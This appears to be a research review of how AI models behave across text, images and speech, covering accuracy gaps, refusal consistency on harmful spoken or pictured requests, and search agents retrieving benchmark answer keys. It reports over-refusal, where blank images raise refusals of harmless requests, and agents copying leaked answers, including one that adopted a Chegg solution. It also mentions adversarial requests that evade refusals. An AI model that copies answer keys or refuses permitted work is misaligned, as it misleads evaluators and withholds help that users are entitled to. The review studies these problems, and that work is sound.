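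The colour results are surprising, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. Most models did better on red or yellow text than on black, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B went from 81.9% on black to 86.8% on red. But each question appeared in only one of six colours, so each colour's score rests on a different set of about 181 questions. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about three points, so the best of the six scores would usually beat the average even if colour had no effect. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) also gives reason for doubt, because restyling a whole passage in its tests had only a minor effect on how two models used the information. Highlighting only the words that held the answer had a much larger effect.

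Font made little difference in REST+, where most models stayed within two points across a plain, a typewriter and a cursive face. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), however, changing the font moved accuracy by up to 47 points, and a handwriting font lowered it most. *Reading, Not Thinking* suggests that the results differ because it measured accuracy and REST+ measured consistency, but REST+ also reported accuracy by font, and it barely changed. Legibility is a likelier reason. Van Sprang and colleagues checked that the cursive font in REST+ was legible even at the lowest resolution, and a more elaborate handwriting font may not be. The studies also used mostly different models.

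### Transcribing the image first

Because models may reason better from text, Van Sprang and colleagues had them write out the text in each image before solving the problem. This raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained 10.1 points on the equation puzzles but lost 3.5 on MMLU. Phi-4 gained 9.0 points on ARC, while GPT-4o-mini lost about 5 on MMLU and InternVL3-2B dropped from 33.3% to 9.3% on the puzzles.

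The models could already transcribe these questions, so copying them out added no missing information. It also used part of a reply that was usually limited to 1,024 tokens, which may explain some of the losses.

Sun and colleagues asked models to transcribe a question from an image and solve it, either in one reply or in two steps, with the transcript sent back as a new text question. On GSM8K, InternVL3-8B scored 42.5% from the image alone, zero when asked to do both in one reply, and 87.9% with two steps. Two steps recovered the loss for that model, but the same procedure lowered GPT-5.2's score from 96.5% to 68.2%. Several models also scored zero on a programming test with two steps, probably because their transcripts lost the indentation that code depends on.

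### Spoken questions

Voice assistants can score much lower than text models. On competition maths, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, measured 6.1% for OpenAI's GPT-realtime and 74.8% for GPT-5. On factual recall, GPT-realtime scored 27.4% and GPT-5 scored 48.3%. Customers can use this comparison to see how much accuracy they give up by choosing the voice product. But as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, a comparison like this cannot isolate the effect of modality, because these are different models and the voice model has to start talking almost at once.

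*Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal. It gave each model the same 1,000 reasoning questions as text and in a synthetic voice. A quarter were "web of lies" puzzles, where the model must decide whether the last person in a chain of truth-tellers and liars is telling the truth. Guessing gets about half of these right.

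The team also tried structured prompts. For the web of lies, they instructed the model to list the people, write down what each one claimed and then work through the claims in order. They gave similar step-by-step instructions for the other questions, suited to each task.

| Accuracy | Speech | Text | Speech, structured prompt | Text, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, all questions | 59.9% | 67.0% | 68.4% | 84.3% |
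| Qwen2.5-Omni, web of lies | 52.8% | 86.8% | 69.2% | 95.6% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, all questions | 53.6% | 66.7% | 62.7% | 77.6% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, web of lies | 50.8% | 91.6% | 75.2% | 87.2% |

With ordinary prompts, nearly all of the gap came from the web-of-lies questions, where both models did little better than guessing on speech. On the other three kinds of question, Qwen2.5-Omni was 1.9 points better on speech and Phi-4-Multimodal was 3.9 points worse.

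To find out whether the models were mishearing names, the researchers replaced every name in the typed puzzles with a random string. Qwen2.5-Omni lost only 3.6 points, compared with its 34-point speech gap, so strange names explain little of the gap. The model still solved 86% of the altered puzzles, so each person almost certainly kept the same string throughout. The test therefore doesn't rule out other kinds of mishearing, such as hearing one name in two different ways or hearing "lies" as something else.

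Hsu and colleagues conclude that the models lose track of which claim belongs to which person, and that the structured prompt "bridges the gap". On the web of lies, the prompt helped by 16 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and 24 for Phi-4-Multimodal, and it worked even when the model wrote a name down wrongly. But Qwen2.5-Omni's speech score was still 26 points below its text score. Across all 1,000 questions, structured prompts helped text more than speech, so the gap widened from 7.1 to 15.9 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 13.1 to 14.9 for Phi-4-Multimodal. The size of the modality effect therefore depends on the prompt.

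Another way to separate hearing from reasoning is to have a speech-recognition program transcribe the question and give the language model the transcript. If mishearing caused the gap, the model should score about as low with an imperfect transcript as with the recording. The same team tested this with Qwen2.5-Omni in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026). On the reasoning questions, the model scored 59.9% from speech, 67.4% from transcripts and 72.7% from the original text. Transcripts recovered more than half of the loss, although a check of 200 recordings found that nearly 5% of the words were transcribed wrongly.

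The order of the formats changed on a spoken version of MMLU, where the scores were 70.2% from speech, 59.2% from transcripts and 73.5% from the original text. Transcripts scored lowest even though they had fewer errors than the transcripts of the reasoning questions. The researchers point out that a transcript also changes the layout of the question, which matters for multiple choice, so this comparison does not cleanly separate the two causes either.

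How much mishearing affects accuracy depends on the task. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared Ultravox, a speech model built on Llama 3.1 8B, with a pipeline that passed transcripts to the same Llama model. When both sorted a news story into the wrong topic, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. The transcript was correct in 81% of those shared errors, so mishearing did not cause them. But when the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, 66% of the shared errors involved a faulty transcript, since one missed "not" can reverse the meaning.

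Accuracy on speech also depends on the recording. When background chatter was as loud as the speaker, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on the reviews fell from 90.4% to 80.2%, while a pipeline with a good transcriber lost 2.6 points. Tests with clean synthetic voices probably understate how much accuracy falls for customers in noisy rooms.

### Why a model that can read still answers differently

Van Sprang and colleagues propose that inconsistency arises when text and image versions of the same content occupy different regions of a model's internal representation. Inside a model, each piece of the input becomes a long list of numbers, or vector, which can be thought of as a point in a space with a great many dimensions. Researchers often compare two such vectors by their cosine similarity:

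similarity(I, T) = (I · T) ÷ (|I| |T|)

Here I is the average vector for an image and T is the average vector for a text. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The team took 1,000 photographs with their labels, such as a picture of a dog and the word "dog", along with images of the written labels. For each image, they checked whether the most similar word was the correct label. Open models that matched more pairs correctly also tended to have a higher RER on REST.

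This correlation covers a small number of models, and a third factor could produce it. Better training, for example, may improve a model both at matching pictures to words and at answering questions in any form. REST scores do rise with scores on MMMU, a general test of image understanding, which fits that reading. The measurement also doesn't quite match the explanation. Matching depends on whether the picture of a dog is closer to "dog" than to "cat", which can be true even if all the pictures lie in one region and all the words in another. Van Sprang and colleagues leave the causal question to future work.

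*Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (Cho and Park, 2026) reports a causal test on three omni models, which handle sound, images and text in one system. The study compared sound with images, rather than images with text, on multiple-choice questions where the two forms led to different answers between 23% and 70% of the time. It found two sets of directions in each model's representation. One set revealed which option the model was about to choose, and the other helped predict whether the sound and image versions would get different answers.

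They then shifted the representation along each set of directions. The largest shift along the answer directions changed between 83% and 100% of the answers. Shifting it along the directions that predicted disagreement changed at most 5%, about as few as shifting it in a random direction. So a pattern can predict inconsistency without causing it, and van Sprang and colleagues' correlation could be an example.

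Cho and Park also tested the idea of separate regions more directly. The models did represent sound and images in separate regions, and a simple classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly. But subtracting the average difference between them barely changed how well disagreement could be predicted. In these models, a fixed distance between modalities therefore does not explain which questions get different answers, though a mismatch that varies from question to question still could.

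To create disagreement on purpose, the two researchers took questions where the model gave the same answer to the sound and image versions, then shifted its representation of the answer in only one version. The answers then differed in 77% to 100% of cases, compared with 5% to 25% when they applied the same shift to both. This shows that a mismatch between the representations is enough to cause inconsistent answers, but not that it is the usual cause. The shift was 40 times the natural spread of the values, and small shifts to one version caused no more disagreement than small shifts to both.

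Speech gives another reason to doubt that making representations more similar would be enough to equalise accuracy. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu and colleagues) examined four models. In two of them, the representations of spoken and typed versions of a question became similar in the middle layers, but the late layers still favoured the correct answer to different degrees for the two versions.

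Sun and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that models reason less when the question is an image. Qwen3-VL-8B's answers averaged 618 characters for typed questions and 32 for images. On GSM8K it scored 93.6% from text and 30.7% from images. The researchers then trained the model to respond to images with the kind of reasoning it wrote for typed questions, leaving the part that processes images unchanged. Its image score rose to 92.7%. A second model, InternVL3-8B, improved similarly.

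This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because it changed the suspected cause and the gap closed. But it covers only two small models, and the training could have helped in other ways. The explanation also fits REST less well, because REST's prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning in every form and gaps remained. The speech results are also mixed. Phi-4-Multimodal reasoned at length about typed puzzles but gave bare answers to 97% of the spoken ones, which looks like the same problem. But telling Qwen2.5-Omni to think step by step about the spoken web of lies task raised its score by only 2.4 points. The gap may not have the same cause in every model.

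### The gap in newer models

The models in REST date from 2025 or earlier. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and found little difference between text and images on printed questions. It scored 92.3% from text and 90.9% from images on MMLU, and 95.8% from text and 96.5% from images on GSM8K. The differences were much larger on real documents and went in both directions. On questions about scientific papers, GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% from extracted text and 77.3% from images of the pages. On questions about Wikipedia articles, it scored 97.5% from text and 71.7% from screenshots. A screenshot may include more than the extracted passage, so these comparisons control for content less well than REST does.

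*VISTA-Bench* (2026) reports that a range of vision-language models lost an average of 15.2 points when knowledge questions appeared as images of text. The gap nearly vanished in some settings when the text had larger letters or standard fonts, so the average partly reflects how hard the researchers made the text to read.

*ChemArgus* (October 2026), a benchmark of chemistry problems with figures, tested newer models by giving each one either the figure or a written description of it. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max scored 6.5 to 7.7 points lower with the figure, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, MiniMax M3 and Grok 4.6 scored 0.4 to 2.0 points higher. *ChemArgus* argues that the difference measures only the effect of modality, because one team wrote all the descriptions. But anyone describing a chemical diagram has to decide what matters in it, which is part of interpreting the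 figure, and some of the advantage of text may come from that help.

Even so, models as recent as Claude Opus 5 still have a gap of seven points. The loss for clean printed text is probably a point or two in strong models. For figures and documents, it varies too much by model and material for one number to be useful. The same-model speech results are a poorer guide to current products because they come mostly from open models of about 7 billion parameters.

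## Whether text, images and speech get the same refusals

A model may refuse a typed request and then help with the same request spoken aloud. Developers teach refusal by training a model on harmful requests, and a model that began as a text chatbot probably learned most of its refusals from typed requests. Spoken and typed versions of a sentence produce different internal representations, as the previous section described. Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety for Whom?* that sounds and images can fall outside what a model's safety training covered.

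Whether spoken requests get the same refusals as typed ones depends on how a product handles speech. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that transcribe speech first from those that feed the sound into the language model. If the transcript is accurate, a model that receives only the transcript should refuse as it would a typed request. But it can't respond to an angry tone or a child's voice, because the transcript leaves those out. A model that takes in the sound can use such cues, but refusals it learned from text may not carry over to speech.

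### When a misunderstanding looks like a refusal

A model can also look safe because it didn't understand the request. Suppose a model understands 100 typed requests for harmful help and complies with 10. When someone reads the same requests aloud, it understands only 60 and complies with 9. Speech looks slightly safer because harmful compliance fell from 10% to 9% of all requests, but compliance rose from 10% to 15% among the requests the model understood.

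A comprehension check makes the second figure available:

harmful compliance when understood = harmful answers to understood requests ÷ understood requests

Aloufi and colleagues applied such a check to Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal. They presented 1,400 harmful requests in 14 categories both as text and in one synthetic voice. A judge model first decided whether each answer related to the request, and the researchers dropped the spoken requests whose answers did not. Phi-4-Multimodal refused 50.0% of the remaining spoken requests, answered 39.6% harmlessly and gave risky or harmful answers to 9.9%. Qwen2-Audio refused 46.2%, answered 41.9% harmlessly and gave risky or harmful answers to 11.4%.

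The team also calculated that safety worsened between text and speech by about 22% for Phi-4-Multimodal and 31% for Qwen2-Audio, in relative terms rather than percentage points. The safety labels are also not very reliable. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with the judge on 96% of the comprehension labels but only 68% of the safety labels.

This check infers understanding from the answer, so a model can pass by refusing even if it only reacted to an alarming word. Han and colleagues test understanding separately. Their benchmark, STOU, pairs 2,902 harmful requests with short first-person videos, like those from smart glasses. They record whether the model refuses, then ask it in another run what the user wants to do and who might come to harm. They count a request as understood if the model gets the action right and identifies most of the harm.

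| Spoken requests | Refused, understood | Refused, not understood | Answered, understood | Answered, not understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9% | 11.2% | 9.9% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.1% | 7.2% | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| VITA-1.5 | 4.3% | 21.7% | 9.4% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 13.9% | 9.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |

Refusal rates are similar for VITA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, at 26.0% and 23.4%. But VITA-1.5 had not understood the request in 83% of its refusals, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Han and colleagues argue that a model that refuses requests it hasn't understood is more likely to fail in unfamiliar situations and to refuse harmless requests. STOU contains no harmless requests, so it doesn't test whether such a model is more likely to refuse them.

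Speech reduced understanding mainly in weak models. VITA-1.5 understood 26.0% of the requests when they were typed and 13.7% when they were spoken, while Gemini 3 Flash and Muse Spark 1.2 each lost less than two percentage points. A model can also score low because it fails to recognize the harm a request would cause. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B identified what the user wanted in 75.3% of spoken requests but the resulting harm in only 37.4%.

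### Spoken requests for explicit harm

Most speech tests use synthetic voices. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) recorded real people for RedVox, the benchmark in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*. It covers English, French, Italian, Spanish and German, and includes both requests for dangerous or criminal help and stereotypes about social groups. Fifty-two researchers contributed recordings, but only half agreed to their release, so the published results use 26 voices.

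Each request comes in three forms. In the speech form, the participant says the harmful part aloud and types a short follow-up. For example, they say that they want to open an illegal gambling parlour and type a request for advice. In the audio form, the whole request is typed and comes with an irrelevant recording of silence, background noise or babble. The text form is the same typed request with no recording. GPT-5.5 graded the answers as safe, unsafe, controversial or "safe by accident". The harm of a controversial answer depends on the context, and a safe-by-accident answer is harmless only because the model misunderstood.

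Across the benchmark, unsafe answers ranged from about 1% for GPT-realtime-2 to 21% for the open model Voxtral. GPT-realtime-2's rate is low partly because it misunderstood some requests, which made 9.9% of its answers safe by accident. Speech had the highest rates of unsafe or controversial answers, from 10% to 44% depending on the model.

Irrelevant sound also made the open models less safe. Voxtral's unsafe or controversial answers rose by up to 20% when a recording accompanied the typed request, though Savoldi and colleagues don't say whether that means percentage points or a relative change. Four of the five open models got worse with all three kinds of recording, and the fifth, Qwen3-Omni, got worse with only one.

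The result for irrelevant sound is better evidence of a modality effect than the result for speech. The typed words were identical with and without the recording, so only the sound can explain a consistent difference. The speech version also changes the wording and splits the request between text and audio. RedVox never tests a request made entirely by voice, which is how most people would use a voice assistant.

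*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whole requests as both text and speech, in English and Chinese, and found little difference. The table shows how often five models refused openly harmful requests or redirected the user to something safe.

| Explicit harm refused | English, text | English, speech | Chinese, text | Chinese, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% | 97.9% | 96.3% |
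| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Mimo-Audio | 93.3% | 94.3% | 93.3% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% | 89.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% | 90.5% | 93.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro refused English requests 9.6 percentage points more often when they were spoken than when they were written. The refusal test did not check comprehension, but misunderstanding probably does not explain the gap. The researchers discarded any clip in which a transcription program got more than 5% of the words wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro, when asked directly, classified 97.8% of the spoken English requests as unsafe. However, Gemini 3 Flash refused Chinese requests slightly less often when they were spoken than when they were written.

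Models refused adversarial versions of the requests less often than the originals, whether typed or spoken, and the spoken versions sometimes got more refusals than the typed ones. On one set of English attacks, Gemini 3 Flash refused 17.4% of the typed requests and 47.7% of the spoken ones, while Kimi-Audio refused 78.0% of the typed requests and 63.3% of the spoken ones.

An older study shows how much the result can depend on the grader. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, gave ten models 520 harmful requests as text and as synthetic speech in six emotions. A simple program searched the answers for refusal phrases such as "I am sorry", and GPT-4o separately judged whether each answer followed the request and contained harmful information. The speech figures below are averages over the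 six emotions.

| Model | No refusal phrase: text | No refusal phrase: speech | Judged unsafe: text | Judged unsafe: speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN 7B | 19.8% | 87.0% | 23.7% | 28.1% |
| SpeechGPT | 8.9% | 29.6% | 19.0% | 15.1% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.2% | 10.1% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.9% | 9.9% | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.0% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.9% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

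Nine of the ten models did worse on speech when scored by counting refusal phrases, but only six did when scored by the judge. SALMONN 7B almost stopped refusing when the requests were spoken, yet its unsafe answers rose by less than five points. Many of its other answers may have been confused or off-topic, although Feng and colleagues did not check comprehension. Counting phrases can also miss harm, because a model may apologise and then help anyway.

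The speaker's emotion changed how often some models gave unsafe answers. SALMONN 7B gave unsafe answers to between 21.7% and 34.2% of requests, depending on the emotion, and Gemini 2.0 Flash to between 2.8% and 4.8%. No single emotion was the worst for every model. Feng and colleagues conclude that moderately strong emotion often carries the greatest risk, but only five of the ten models clearly had their highest unsafe rate at that level, some by about a percentage point or less. Even without emotion, speech made a difference for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of requests in a neutral voice and 1.4% of typed requests.

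### Harm that only the sound reveals

In the second part of VoxSafeBench, the words are harmless and the risk comes from the voice or background sound. For example, a child asks how to use a power drill, or someone with slurred speech asks for driving directions home. Wang and colleagues reminded the models that the voice and background sound might matter, but did not tell them what to listen for. A model got credit only if it mentioned the cue and then warned the speaker, redirected them or declined the request.

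The researchers also asked each model directly about the cue, for example whether the speaker was a child or an adult. In a third run, they wrote the cue out in words.

| Cue and model | Recognised when asked | Acted on the sound | Acted on the written cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice: Gemini 3 Pro | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Child's voice: Qwen3-Omni, thinking | 92.0% | 18.5% | 58.0% |
| Slurred speech: Gemini 3 Pro | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
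| Slurred speech: Qwen3-Omni, thinking | 81.6% | 25.9% | 62.5% |
| Angry voice: Gemini 3 Pro | 64.3% | 16.3% | 32.0% |
| Angry voice: Qwen3-Omni, thinking | 48.0% | 1.3% | 22.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro could usually tell that the speaker was a child and usually responded suitably when told so in writing, but it acted on the voice alone less than half the time. So its main problem with children's voices was acting on what it heard. But with anger, even the written cue often failed to produce the response Wang and colleagues wanted.

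Some of these scores are low because the grading was strict. A cautious answer that never mentioned the child got no credit, even if it would have kept the child safe. A model that acts on a speaker's voice may also mistake an adult for a child and withhold ordinary help. The best model correctly sorted speakers into children, middle-aged adults and older adults 76.0% of the time, compared with 95.0% for people.

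Han and colleagues tested child and adult voices on openly harmful requests and on requests whose harm depended on the scene. They gave 290 STOU requests in five synthetic voices to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, whose unsafe response rate stayed between 68.3% and 72.1%, with no measurable difference for children's voices.

### Why the speech results conflict

Three of the studies tested Qwen2-Audio on English requests, and their figures for unsafe answers differ sixfold.

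| Study | Requests | What counted as unsafe | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Direct requests for harm, spoken | Following the request and giving harmful information | 1.8% |
| Savoldi and colleagues | Requests for harm and stereotypes, in all input forms | Endorsing or helping with the request | 5% |
| Aloufi and colleagues | Fourteen categories, spoken and understood | Giving any risky information, even with a warning | 11.4% |

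In Feng and colleagues' comparison, switching Qwen2-Audio from text to speech changed its refusal rate by only half a percentage point. The choice of requests and grading rules can therefore matter much more than the modality, so a refusal rate near 50% in one study need not contradict a rate above 90% in another. For example, Aloufi and colleagues count harmless answers separately from refusals, and adding the two together brings Phi-4-Multimodal to 89.6%.

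Much of the apparent contradiction between RedVox and VoxSafeBench comes from testing different models. Voxtral and Phi-4-Multimodal had the worst results on RedVox, and VoxSafeBench did not include them. Qwen3-Omni did well on both. Newer models also tend to be safer. On RedVox, Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe answers about 10% of the time, while its successor Qwen3-Omni did so 3.4% of the time.

For some models, the share of unsafe answers depends heavily on language. On RedVox, 5.1% of answers in English were unsafe, compared with 10.0% in the other four languages, and Voxtral's rate rose from 14% in English to 28% in Spanish and French. VoxSafeBench found smaller and less consistent gaps between English and Chinese for explicit harm. English-only tests would miss such differences. Savoldi and colleagues found that only 8% of 38 speech models came with any safety evaluation in a language other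 than English.

How openly a request states its harmful intent may matter most. Qwen2.5-Omni gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of Feng and colleagues' spoken requests, but its 7-billion-parameter version gave unsafe answers to 76.6% of the requests in STOU. Many STOU requests sound more ordinary, such as one for help filming a woman without her noticing. Wording can't explain the whole gap, because the two tests also used different judges and STOU added video. It is also unclear whether speech weakened the model's refusals, because Han and colleagues did not report refusal rates for typed versions of the requests.

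Synthetic voices probably explain less. Wang and colleagues had three adults re-record the scripts for several of their sound-cue tests, and the average scores changed by no more than 3.2 points. They did not repeat the explicit-harm test with human voices, so the effect there could be larger.

### Images and over-refusal

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten vision-language models with three kinds of typed request and eight image conditions. When the typed request was openly harmful, five models refused more than 90% of the time whatever the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate on these requests fell from 90.7% without an image to 76.9% with a harmful one. Qwen3-VL-2B's rose from 85.6% without an image to between 88% and 99% with any image, even a blank one.

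The study also tested harmful images with neutral typed prompts. Models refused 61% to 100% of the time when the image showed harmful text, and 10% to 93% when it was a natural picture of something harmful. Harmful text therefore seems to trigger refusals more reliably than harmful pictures, even when both are given as images. To measure over-refusal, the study paired harmless requests with the same images. Nine of the ten models refused fewer than 26% of harmless requests that came with a harmful image, and fewer than 7% with no image.

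Images do not always increase over-refusal. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 1.06% of simple factual questions about a scene described in text and 0.51% when the scene was an image. The questions were harmless, so fewer refusals were an improvement. The paper suggests that images bypass safety mechanisms, but a drop of half a percentage point on harmless questions is weak evidence about harmful requests.

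*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found much larger effects from images that had nothing to do with the request. Attaching a blank canvas raised refusals of harmless requests by 54 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 30 for GPT-4o mini and 23 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A line drawing raised them by 48, 31 and 52 points respectively. Neither image contained text, so misread words can't explain the refusals.

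A test made up only of harmful requests could count this behaviour as a safety gain. Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful help on only 2% of the plain harmful requests, so there was almost no harmful help for a blank image to prevent, but adding one raised refusals of harmless requests by 29 points. In RedVox, adding a recording with no useful content instead made open models more likely to help with harmful requests. Evaluators comparing modalities therefore need to run the typed requests both with and without an empty attachment, and to include harmless requests in both runs.

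## Whether web search raises accuracy or finds the answer key

Unlike changing the modality, turning on web search gives the model new material, which may contain the right answer, a wrong one or the benchmark's answer key. A higher score with search on can mean that the model found information it lacked, confirmed a guess or copied the answer key.

### From question to answer

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked chatbots in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). The question was based on a BBC Hindi article that gave 7%. One model found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%, according to a summary by members of the team (*Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, Stanford HAI, 2026).

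A search-assisted answer takes five steps, and each can add or remove errors. The model first decides whether to search. If it relies on memory, it will miss anything that happened after its training, but if it searches unnecessarily, a misleading page may lead it to abandon a correct answer. It then writes a query. A good query can clarify a vague question, but one that repeats the user's mistake will tend to return pages about the wrong thing.

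The search engine then ranks the pages, and the model opens some of them. The model probably went wrong on the sailors question at this point, because the English site covered the right subject but gave a different figure. In the fourth step, the model reads the pages. Reading can correct a false memory, but the model can also attach a number to the wrong country or drop a word such as "proposed".

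Finally, the model combines what it has read with what it remembers. Its memory can lead it to reject a page, whether the page is right or wrong. One BBC article said the India–Bangladesh border was 2,500 miles (about 4,023 km) long. The researchers marked the usual figure, 4,096 km, wrong because it didn't match the article. "Accuracy" in their audit therefore means agreement with one BBC story, and a model can lose marks for a figure that is just as defensible.

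### Six chatbots and the day's news

The audit ran for 14 days in February 2026. Each day Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 five-option questions from the latest articles on each of six BBC services, and six chatbots answered them with their own web search switched on. This produced 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers. The team later gave four of the models altered questions, each containing one false premise.

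| Model | Correct, all six services | Correct, false premise | False premise flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

The researchers also ran models on the US and Canada questions with search off. Accuracy was 89% to 97% with search and 51% to 61% without it. Grok 4's accuracy fell the most, by 46 points, and GPT-5's the least, by 31. This is good evidence that search can raise accuracy without finding an answer key, because the questions were only hours old and nobody had had time to post one. The scores without search are far above the 20% expected from guessing, so the models must have inferred a good deal from background knowledge and the answer options.

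The answer options inflate the scores. On one day in April, the team asked the same questions with and without them. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with options and about 71% without. It fell by 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4 and 22 for GPT-4o-mini, but the models' ranking didn't change. Options let a model eliminate wrong answers and may also suggest what to search for. People asking about the news don't have such a list, so the lower figure is a better estimate of the accuracy they would get.

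Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this to retrieval rather than poor Hindi. The runs without search support this explanation, since models answered nearly 60% of the Hindi questions correctly, about the same share as in English. Search raised accuracy less in Hindi, by as little as 15 points for GPT-5. But the researchers sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have brought back more English pages than a reader in Delhi would get. BBC Hindi also carried more local, transport and education stories, which were harder in every language. Comparing stories on similar topics reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

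Each false-premise question changed one detail of a real story. One asked what share of the Project 2025 policy plan the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation", but the article credited the 53% figure to a different group. The model could also choose a sixth option, that it had too little information. The four models scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same service, but GPT-5 fell to 19% on the false-premise ones, barely above the 17% expected from guessing.

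Some of that collapse may come from the format. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false premises but chose the right option only 46% of the time. In conversation, it could have helped the user by giving the 53% figure and correcting the source, but the test offered no such option. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that Grok 4 came first because it often found the true facts without detecting the error. But they also say that the model abstains in a correct answer, so it is unclear how much finding the facts would have helped. Search was on throughout, so the test doesn't show whether search made models more or less likely to accept false premises.

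Three judge models sorted all 1,497 wrong answers by where the error began. They attributed 38.8% to finding no useful page and 32.7% to finding a page on the right topic with different details. The researchers summarise this combined 71.5% as a failure of "retrieval, not reasoning", but retrieval also takes reasoning, because a chatbot writes its own queries and chooses which pages to trust. The judges were also unanimous on only 54.5% of the errors. Still, misreading a correct source accounted for just 3.3%, so reading the same pages more accurately would have prevented few of the errors.

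### Three levels of contamination

Many benchmarks are on the web with their answers. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), which named the problem, found that search agents retrieved copies of the test with answers from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, for about 3% of questions on three benchmarks. One was Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Briefly's *Search-capable AI agents may cheat on benchmark tests* reports that blocking the site lowered the accuracy of Perplexity's agents on the affected questions by about 15%. Since those questions were 3% of the total, the overall score fell by less than half a point. Blocking one site doesn't remove copies elsewhere, so the full effect may be larger.

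In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the VoxSafeBench team) looked for those other copies. They used six medical benchmarks to test agents that search repeatedly before answering, and distinguished three levels of contamination.

With benchmark metadata leakage, the search results include an address that points to a benchmark or a site that hosts such material. The researchers detected it by comparing each address with a list of patterns, such as dataset names, Hugging Face, GitHub and the study-card site Quizlet. Question-context leakage means that a page contains the question's wording or very specific background to it, but not the answer. To detect it, they measured

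overlap = length of the longest string shared by page and question ÷ length of the question

Explicit answer leakage occurs when the agent retrieves content containing both the question and its answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro classified whether this had happened. In a human check on one benchmark, it had detected 83.3% of the explicit leaks with no false positives, though this result seems to be based on only about a dozen leaks. On another benchmark, 94.85% of the leaks it flagged were real.

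The main tests used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba. The percentages of questions affected below come from the study's counts.

| Benchmark | Questions | Metadata leakage | Explicit answer found | Accuracy, search off | Accuracy, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MMLU, medical | 544 | 29.8% | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
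| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | 0.9% | 28.4% | 40.6% |
| HLE, medical | 149 | 48.3% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |

Metadata leakage is common, but it is weak evidence of cheating. A search engine may return a GitHub page that the agent did not search for and never opens. Questions with this kind of leakage had higher accuracy than the rest on four benchmarks and lower accuracy on two. Hard questions may also produce more leakage because the agent searches for longer. Finding the question without its answer did not reliably raise accuracy either.

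Finding a leaked answer greatly improved the agent's results. On MedQA, the agent had the right answer at 7.7% of the turns where an explicit leak occurred and at 89.7% of the turns that followed. The first figure is low partly because the researchers counted turns with no answer yet as wrong. In one transcript, the agent found the solution on Chegg, a homework-help site, and adopted it in place of its own reasoning.

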